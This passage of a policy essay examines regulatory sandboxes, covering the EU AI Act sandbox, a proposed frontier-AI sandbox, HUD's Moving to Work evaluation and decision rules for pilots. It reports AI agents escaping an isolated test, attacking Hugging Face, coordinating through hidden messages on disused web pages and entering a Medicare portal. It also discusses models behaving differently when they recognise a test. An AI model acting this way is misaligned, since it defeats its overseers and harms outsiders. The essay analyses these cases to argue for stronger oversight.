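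The sandbox would cover the two groups of systems that the AI Office itself supervises. The first is products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The second is AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems of the first kind, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure, systems for courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

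The amendment gives small companies priority in the EU-level sandbox, but few of them train their own general-purpose models, so most eligible applicants will probably be large companies. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally go to a national sandbox.

The amendment covers AI systems, while the Act's duties for the underlying models are separate and enforced only by the Commission. The amendment does not specify whether following the Office's guidance on a chatbot would also protect a developer from fines over its model. The original Act already left similar doubts. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) found it less clear than it could be about how its rules apply during a sandbox.

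Developers also have limited need for a European sandbox. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) says that the Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test an unreleased model in its own laboratory without asking permission. A sandbox becomes useful when the company wants to test on real users or get guidance on the law before launch.

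As a way of learning about rules, the EU design is better than the American bills. "Evidence-based regulatory learning" is one of its stated aims, and authorities' reports must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for changing the Act. The Commission may read every exit report, according to *Article 57*, even those that the public cannot see. But there is little to read so far. When EU negotiators agreed on the amendments in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

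### Why a small pilot says little about a frontier model

Severe harms are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases without harm. A popular chatbot could provide that many cases, but even a rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean thousands of harmful conversations. OpenAI said in March 2025 that more than 400 million people used ChatGPT. If each of them had one conversation, that rate would mean more than 4,000 harmful ones.

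For catastrophes, conversations are the wrong unit. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. Suppose five large developers go three years without such an incident. That makes 15 developer-years, and the highest yearly chance still plausible for each developer is

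1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So a record with no catastrophes would be consistent with nearly one a year across the five companies. To lower the upper limit on the risk to 1 in 1,000 per company per year, the same five would need about 600 years without a catastrophe.

A pilot therefore has to count lesser events that could lead to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act lists some of these as "critical safety incidents", including unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. These incidents may be common enough to count. But most of them happen inside the company, so an outsider can count them only with honest reports from the company or access to its systems.

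There are too few frontier laboratories to compare exempt firms with the rest, a problem other AI pilots share. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five. Comparing states would not work either, because a developer normally releases the same model in every state.

General-purpose models also have no fixed list of uses. Utah could review Doctronic's 191 drugs and remove two, but nobody can list everything people will ask a frontier model to do. A pilot would probably admit vetted customers first, and 300,000 harmless requests from hospitals and engineering firms would provide almost no evidence about what happens when somebody wants help with a weapon. The cases also aren't independent, because once one person finds a wording that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it.

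The model and its users change as well. The FRONTIER Act would require a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. OpenAI also estimated in its submission that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the cost would fall a hundredfold over a two-year waiver, and uses that were unaffordable at the start might be common by the end.

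The people at risk may have no connection to the pilot. A patient can agree to let software renew a prescription and complain if it goes wrong. But if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to take part and may not know which company to complain to.

A frontier model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Many kinds of oversight work poorly for frontier AI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), partly because it is "a checked system that can read the check and plan around it". Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the tests it does not recognise. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.2%:

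0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 1%. A larger pilot would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the error. Correcting it requires comparing test results with a sample of real use, which requires access to the developer's logs.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, August 2026). This shows that a test can change what a model does, but not how often models recognise tests.

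### What the 2026 incidents showed about self-reporting

The agents in that test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. They broke out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated and left one another messages on disused web pages and old wikis, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* recounts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

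On 26 August, OpenAI and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An outside investigation could therefore establish a good deal within six weeks.

But METR also depended on the company it was investigating. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing services from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but a company that supplies the tools can decline to supply them next time, and a model used to read the logs may miss the same things as other models in its family.

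In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government received no notice to act on until September. These dates do not show when OpenAI itself found out.

A deadline for reporting would only partly solve this. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. A company that monitors its agents badly could therefore report an incident months after it happened and still comply. Someone has to check whether the company is looking for incidents, which an audit can do.

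Neither incident took place in a regulatory sandbox, so they are not direct evidence of how well a supervised one would work, but they do suggest that an isolated test environment is no substitute for supervision. OpenAI's 2025 submission proposed putting testing facilities on secure federal premises. Officials there might notice an escape sooner, but the premises might not prevent one, since the July test was also supposed to be isolated.

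### The case for a frontier sandbox

Regulators currently learn about frontier models mostly from documents. In a sandbox, officials could question the engineers and test a model before its release, while the developer can still change it easily. OpenAI also suggested that the government give companies classified information about threats, which an auditor cannot provide.

This benefit depends on having enough staff. Understaffing put HUD years behind in reading its agencies' reports. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute thinks that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors,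 because the team would have only about five laboratories to cover.

Companies' main argument for sandboxes is legal certainty. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills of every kind, not just those on frontier AI, by March 2025 and warned that the patchwork would slow American developers. By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier laws in force or on the way, and Connecticut had a narrower one. Skadden notes that Illinois's law generally tracks California's and New York's. These three laws still differ in details, so a developer may have to write several versions of the same report. A sandbox could let a developer file one report for all of them, but so could an ordinary agreement between the states.

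The strongest argument is for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and monitor its models continuously. An annual auditor would probably have arrived months after the three-day attack on Hugging Face, but an evaluator with live access to the logs might have noticed the unauthorised message board as it filled up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed his company to them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company asked for an exemption in return, so regulators may not need to offer one. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and a sandbox agreement could make the promise binding for as long as the exemption lasts.

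Close contact between supervisors and the organizations they oversee has drawbacks, and it did not lead HUD's staff to check their agencies' records. *Who Can Say No?* suggests fixed terms for supervisors, declarations of interest, technical advice from outside the laboratory, and a waiting period before a supervisor may work for the laboratory. It also suggests a review of the supervisor's decisions not to act, because a power that nobody uses is easy to overlook.

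The cost of audits is a serious objection for a small housing agency, but it matters much less for frontier AI developers. METR's $400,000 in computing is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois starts requiring audits. Salaries would add to that, but not enough to be a serious burden for a company of this size.

### What a frontier scheme would have to keep

| Duty | Treatment in a sandbox | Reason |
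|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Keep from the first year | No earlier audits exist to serve as a baseline |
| Incident reports to the government | Keep, and add notice to the outsiders affected | The victims may not be customers |
| Outside evaluators' access to logs and unreleased models | Keep, and publish every limit on it | Test results alone may understate harm |
| Liability for severe harm | Keep | Outsiders have not agreed to the risk |
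| Risk assessment after a major change | Keep | Earlier results describe another version |
| Publishing a report on each model | Allow a delay if the regulator gets the report first | The regulator still has the evidence |
| Separate filings in each state | Replace with one | The same information reaches every state |

Several of these terms are already in the draft FRONTIER Act, which would require licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers at least every six months. They would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. Each report would have to describe any limits on what the assessors could see. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because some of the models in the Hugging Face attack were unreleased.

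The bill allows companies to pay for their own audits, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This is normal in accounting, but it still gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. In a sandbox, the regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues for "no blanket safe harbor" from liability for severe harms. The EU's sandboxes keep participants liable, which some critics say deters developers, according to The Regulatory Review. That may be true of a small start-up, but a frontier developer gives up nothing by joining because it faces the same liability outside the sandbox.

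A supervisor also needs the power to stop a test. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That bar is reasonable for taking a product away from millions of users, but much too high for pausing an experiment a company has volunteered for. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and publication of every decision to override a stop, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

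Under these terms, a developer would submit one filing instead of several, get some delay in publication and receive early guidance on how the law applies. OpenAI asked for much more in 2025, and a company that wants to avoid state audits would have little reason to apply.

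## How results are used to extend, copy or end an exemption

A frontier sandbox that kept its audits and incident reports would give officials good evidence by the time the agreement ended. They would still have to decide whether to renew the exemption, offer it to other companies or restore the old rule, and under most schemes they can do so without looking at the results. In Moving to Work, the biggest decisions were made before most of the evidence was available.

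### Expanding first and evaluating afterwards

In 2012, GAO told Congress that enlarging the demonstration would let more agencies fit their programmes to local conditions. But it warned that HUD's data and monitoring were so weak that Congress would struggle to know whether the new agencies or their tenants had benefited. Congress enlarged it anyway at the end of 2015, when the appropriations act for 2016 extended the existing agreements to 2028 and authorised HUD to admit another 100 agencies over seven years. HUD was already behind in reviewing the existing agencies' reports. It had estimated in 2015 that the expansion would need many more staff, and by January 2018 it had not decided who would do the work.

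The same act required HUD to admit the new agencies in groups and evaluate each group. This improved on the 1990s, when HUD required no rigorous evaluation. But the evaluators submitted their final report on the first group in September 2024, after the seven years had ended, too late to affect how many agencies Congress let in. Congress could have authorised 50 places and made the other 50 depend on results from the first 50.

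The new exemptions also run for 20 years, and the evaluators' last figures for the first group are from 2023, when few of its agencies had used their waivers for much more than a year. Long terms help agencies borrow for buildings, because lenders need to be convinced that an agency's income will last. Chicago could raise private money partly because HUD had committed its funding for ten years. But lenders don't need work requirements to last 20 years, so HUD could have promised stable funding for that long and made the new rent and work rules expire after five years unless it renewed them.

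The original agreements expire in 2028, so what to do with the oldest participants will soon have to be decided again. HUD still had no replacement for its standard metrics in February 2026, so it has little time to collect comparable figures before then.

### HUD's use of a null result

HUD published the evaluation by Geyer and colleagues with a foreword by John Gibbs, a senior official in its research office. Gibbs acknowledges that the evaluators found no significant positive effect on costs, self-sufficiency or housing choice. He suggests they might have missed one because they did not separate waivers meant to encourage work from the others, and because they may have looked too early. He adds that "no evidence indicates" that the freedoms raised costs or made tenants worse off, which he considers consistent with other studies of the programme. The agencies also welcomed their autonomy.

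Much of this is reasonable. The agencies had only begun to use their waivers, and an average over many different policies can hide a good one. But a separate analysis of the work-related waivers would have had trouble finding anything either. Only five agencies had started to require tenants to work, and comparing five agencies with the ten controls gives a minimum detectable effect of

2.8 × √(1/5 + 1/10) ≈ 1.5

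standard deviations, half as large again as for the whole group. And if it was too early to see benefits, it was too early to see some harms, such as what happens to a family that fails to meet a work requirement and loses its home.

Showing that an exemption does no serious harm takes a different test from showing that it brings a benefit. The regulator first has to say how much harm would be serious, and then show that the whole plausible range for the effect falls below that level. If HUD had set a 5% limit on extra costs, the comparison with matched agencies would have narrowly met it, but the lottery's much wider range would have gone far beyond it. So the evaluation gives some support to Gibbs's statement about costs, and less to his statement about tenants, because nobody set a limit on harm to them.

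Other studies' findings on the programme are also more mixed than he suggests. GAO found higher costs and lower voucher use at participants, but it neither attributed these to the exemptions nor ruled the exemptions out as a cause.

HUD requested no money for public housing or housing vouchers for fiscal 2026. Gibbs gives two reasons for this: Moving to Work has taught HUD about "the benefits of deregulation", and states should decide for themselves how to support affordable housing. The first reason has hardly any support in the evaluation, which found no significant benefit from deregulation at these agencies. The second is a political view that an administration can hold whatever an evaluation finds.

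Every exempt agency in the evaluation kept its federal funding, and in 2023 the first group received more per household than the comparison agencies. No agency in the study had to operate without federal money or under a state programme, so the results cannot show what would happen to tenants if all agencies did.

A null result like this one would support letting the 31 agencies continue for a few more years, because it makes a very large rise in costs unlikely. It would also support a second study of one or two waivers. It would not support repealing the ordinary rules for every agency or abolishing Moving to Work.

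### Why exemptions are hard to end

By the end of 2023, 15 of the 31 agencies in the first group reported using their freedom to move money between programmes. According to Geyer and colleagues, four topped up the salary of a staff member who ran the exemption or helped tenants find work, and four paid for services such as job training or transport. Three put money into building or repairing homes, and two covered the cost of letting voucher holders rent more expensive homes. If HUD withdrew the exemption, those staff members' jobs would be at risk, and some of those voucher holders might have to pay more or move.

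Some agencies could start quickly because they were already using similar temporary waivers, which HUD had allowed during the Covid-19 emergency.

Other changes cannot be reversed. Keene sold most of its public housing to its nonprofit affiliate, and ending its exemption would not bring the buildings back under the old programme. Reversible changes still cost money to undo. A company that has let its reviewers go would have to hire new ones before it could restore a human check.

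Participants have a strong incentive to explain these costs to officials. The people who might gain from the old rule are scattered, and many do not know that it protected them. The office that runs the scheme would lose part of its work if the exemptions ended. Tenant groups and auditors do object, but nobody in the scheme is responsible for defending the old rule at renewal. Utah's Medical Licensing Board took on something like this role when it asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, but it could only write a letter. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency that wrote the rule would have no vote on renewal.

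If people have come to rely on an exemption, that is a fair reason to end it slowly. For example, a tenant who took a job because her rent would not rise until her next income review should keep that arrangement until then. But reliance is a poor reason to keep an exemption forever, because people's reliance grows every year, however the exemption performs.

A designer can limit the problem in the agreement itself:

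- The exemption expires on a fixed date unless someone signs a renewal.
- The participant submits a plan for returning to the old rule, with its cost, before the pilot opens.
- Steps that nobody can reverse, such as selling a building, need separate approval.
- An official from the agency that enforces the rule writes the case for restoring it, and publishes it with the results.

A fixed expiry date can also force a successful pilot service to stop if the legislature has not changed the law by then. Utah's agreements can last at most three years, so the state would need solid results by about the end of the second year to leave time to pass a bill.

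### How results are meant to travel in the EU

In the EU, a company leaves a sandbox with an exit report that includes its results. Under the EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, as amended this year, it can also ask the authority for written proof of the activities it completed successfully, and use both documents when it seeks the assessment that a high-risk system needs before sale.

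The Commission adopted detailed rules for AI sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Under the recitals, which the Norwegian legal database Europalov reproduces in *KI-forordningen* (2026), assessors should take the exit report "positively" into account, although leaving a sandbox is not an approval. A company therefore has good reason to want a favourable report, and the authority that writes it has been advising the company for months.

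It is harder for the results to reach other regulators. The Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate their enforcement, may read an exit report only if the company agrees, according to the EU AI Act's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Publication needs the company's consent too, and companies will probably agree more readily when the report is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 20 projects succeed and 8 fail, and that companies release 9 of the good reports and 2 of the bad ones. The true success rate is 60%, but a reader would see

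9 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 82%

National authorities could correct for this in their required annual reports by counting every project they admitted and stating how each one ended, without revealing any company's secrets.

Other parts of the November rules should make results easier to copy. When authorities choose participants, they should consider how far the lessons would apply to the rest of the sector. They should use common templates and publish exit reports in an official EU language, preferably one that many companies understand. The Board and the Commission are to evaluate the sandboxes together, and may delegate the work to an independent body. Making independent evaluation optional is a weak safeguard, since the Commission also promotes the sandboxes. The Commission must also build a single online interface with information on all AI sandboxes, according to the European Parliament's research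 service (EPRS, 2026).

On 9 September the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, together with the European Innovation Act. Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026) reports the Commission's explanation that sandboxes already exist in some areas of EU law but follow no common approach. The proposal offers a shared framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, while AI sandboxes keep their own rules. If a European country piloted prescribing software and also relaxed its own rules on who may prescribe, the AI Act might therefore cover the software and the Recommendation might cover the relaxed rules.

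Member states had agreed on the Recommendation by 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The Recommendation calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. Each scheme should also set out an "exit strategy", by which the Council means a way to put the product on the market after testing. This covers how a successful company leaves the sandbox, but a country will still need to decide how to change or restore its own rule.

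The Recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This would work only if national officials saw each other's failures as well as their successes, and the consent rule for AI exit reports is a poor model for that kind of sharing.

### A decision table

A regulator can largely decide how it will use a pilot's results before the pilot opens, when nobody knows whom they will favour. It needs to set a margin (the most extra harm it would accept) and a target (the smallest gain that would justify a change), then write down what it will do for each likely result. The rows below are used in order, so if a pilot's data are unreliable, the later rows don't apply.

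| Result | How to recognise it | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable data | An outside checker finds more errors or missing records than the agreement allows | Return to the old procedure; repair the records and restart once, or end | The agency that enforces the rule, on the checker's finding |
| Clear harm | The whole plausible range for extra harm lies above the margin | End, using the plan for returning to the old rule | The enforcing agency; the supervisor can suspend the pilot at once |
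| Null with low power | The range for extra harm runs from below the margin to above it | Redesign; extend once, without widening, and only if the new design could settle the question | The enforcing agency, on an independent evaluator's advice |
| Clear benefit | The whole range for extra harm lies below the margin, and the gain reaches the target | Extend, then widen in stages with a new comparison group each time | The enforcing agency; only the body that made the rule can change it for everyone |
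| Null with enough power | The range for extra harm lies below the margin, but the gain misses the target | End, unless the rule is costly enough to justify repeal | The enforcing agency; the body that made the rule for a repeal |

The office that recruited the participants can give advice but does not make the decision in any row. Under this table, the findings from the first Moving to Work expansion group would have counted as a null result with low statistical power, so HUD would have had to redesign the test before drawing a lesson from it.

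Officials can ignore a table, and a legislature cannot bind its successors. Some departures from the table will also be sensible, because nobody can foresee everything. The agreement can require anyone who departs from the table to publish the reason under their own name. A determined minister could still ignore the table, but would find it much harder to present a weak result as a strong one.

### A prescribing pilot with invented numbers

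The figures in this example are invented. For one year, a state lets a company's software renew prescriptions. The state randomly assigns half the requests to the software alone. For the other half, a physician checks the software's decision before the pharmacy receives it. The company's physicians later review every case and record the wrong renewals.

The licensing agency sets its terms in advance. It allows a margin of 5 extra wrong renewals per 1,000 requests. Its target is a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of patients who collect their next prescription on time, which the state can see in pharmacy records. Outside physicians will recheck 200 files that the state picks from those the company recorded as correct. If more than 2 are wrong, the agency will treat the data as unreliable.

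| Result | Wrong renewals, software alone | Wrong renewals, physician first | Extra per 1,000 (95% range) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 of 6,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 1.0 (−2.6 to 4.6) | Extend and widen, if on-time collection meets the target |
| B | 120 of 6,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 10.0 (5.7 to 14.3) | End |
| C | 7 of 600 | 6 of 600 | 1.7 (−10.0 to 13.4) | Redesign |
| D | As in A, but the recheck finds 10 wrong files in 200 | As in A | Unusable | Return to physician checks; repair or end |

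In result A, the range reaches 3.6 on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(0.011 × 0.989 ÷ 6,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 6,000) ≈ 0.0036

The upper end is just inside the margin. Suppose 78% of the software's patients collect their next prescription on time, compared with 71% of the others. This 7-point gain is well above the target, so the agency extends the exemption, admits more companies and starts a new comparison group. The licensing law still applies to everyone else until the legislature changes it.

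The estimate in result C is nearly as good as the one in A, but the company had too few customers to provide as much evidence. At 600 requests a year in each half, it would need ten years to gather as much as A. The agency could pool its cases with those of nine similar companies, provided that all of them record wrong renewals in the same way. If the agency cannot find such companies, the exemption should lapse.

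Result D would have passed without the recheck. The recheck found 10 wrong files in 200, which suggests that about 5% of the renewals the company called correct, or roughly 300, were wrong. The company had reported 66 wrong renewals. The agency does not know whether the reviewers were careless or the company was hiding mistakes, but it can bring back the physicians' check without finding out.

Result B is the hardest to defend if the software also raised on-time collection by 7 points. For every 60 extra wrong renewals, about 420 more patients would have collected their medicine on time, and people who stop taking blood pressure drugs also come to harm. Some physicians would accept that trade. If the agency would too, it should have set a wider margin at the start, when no company was waiting for an answer and it could ask physicians and patients how many wrong renewals they would tolerate.
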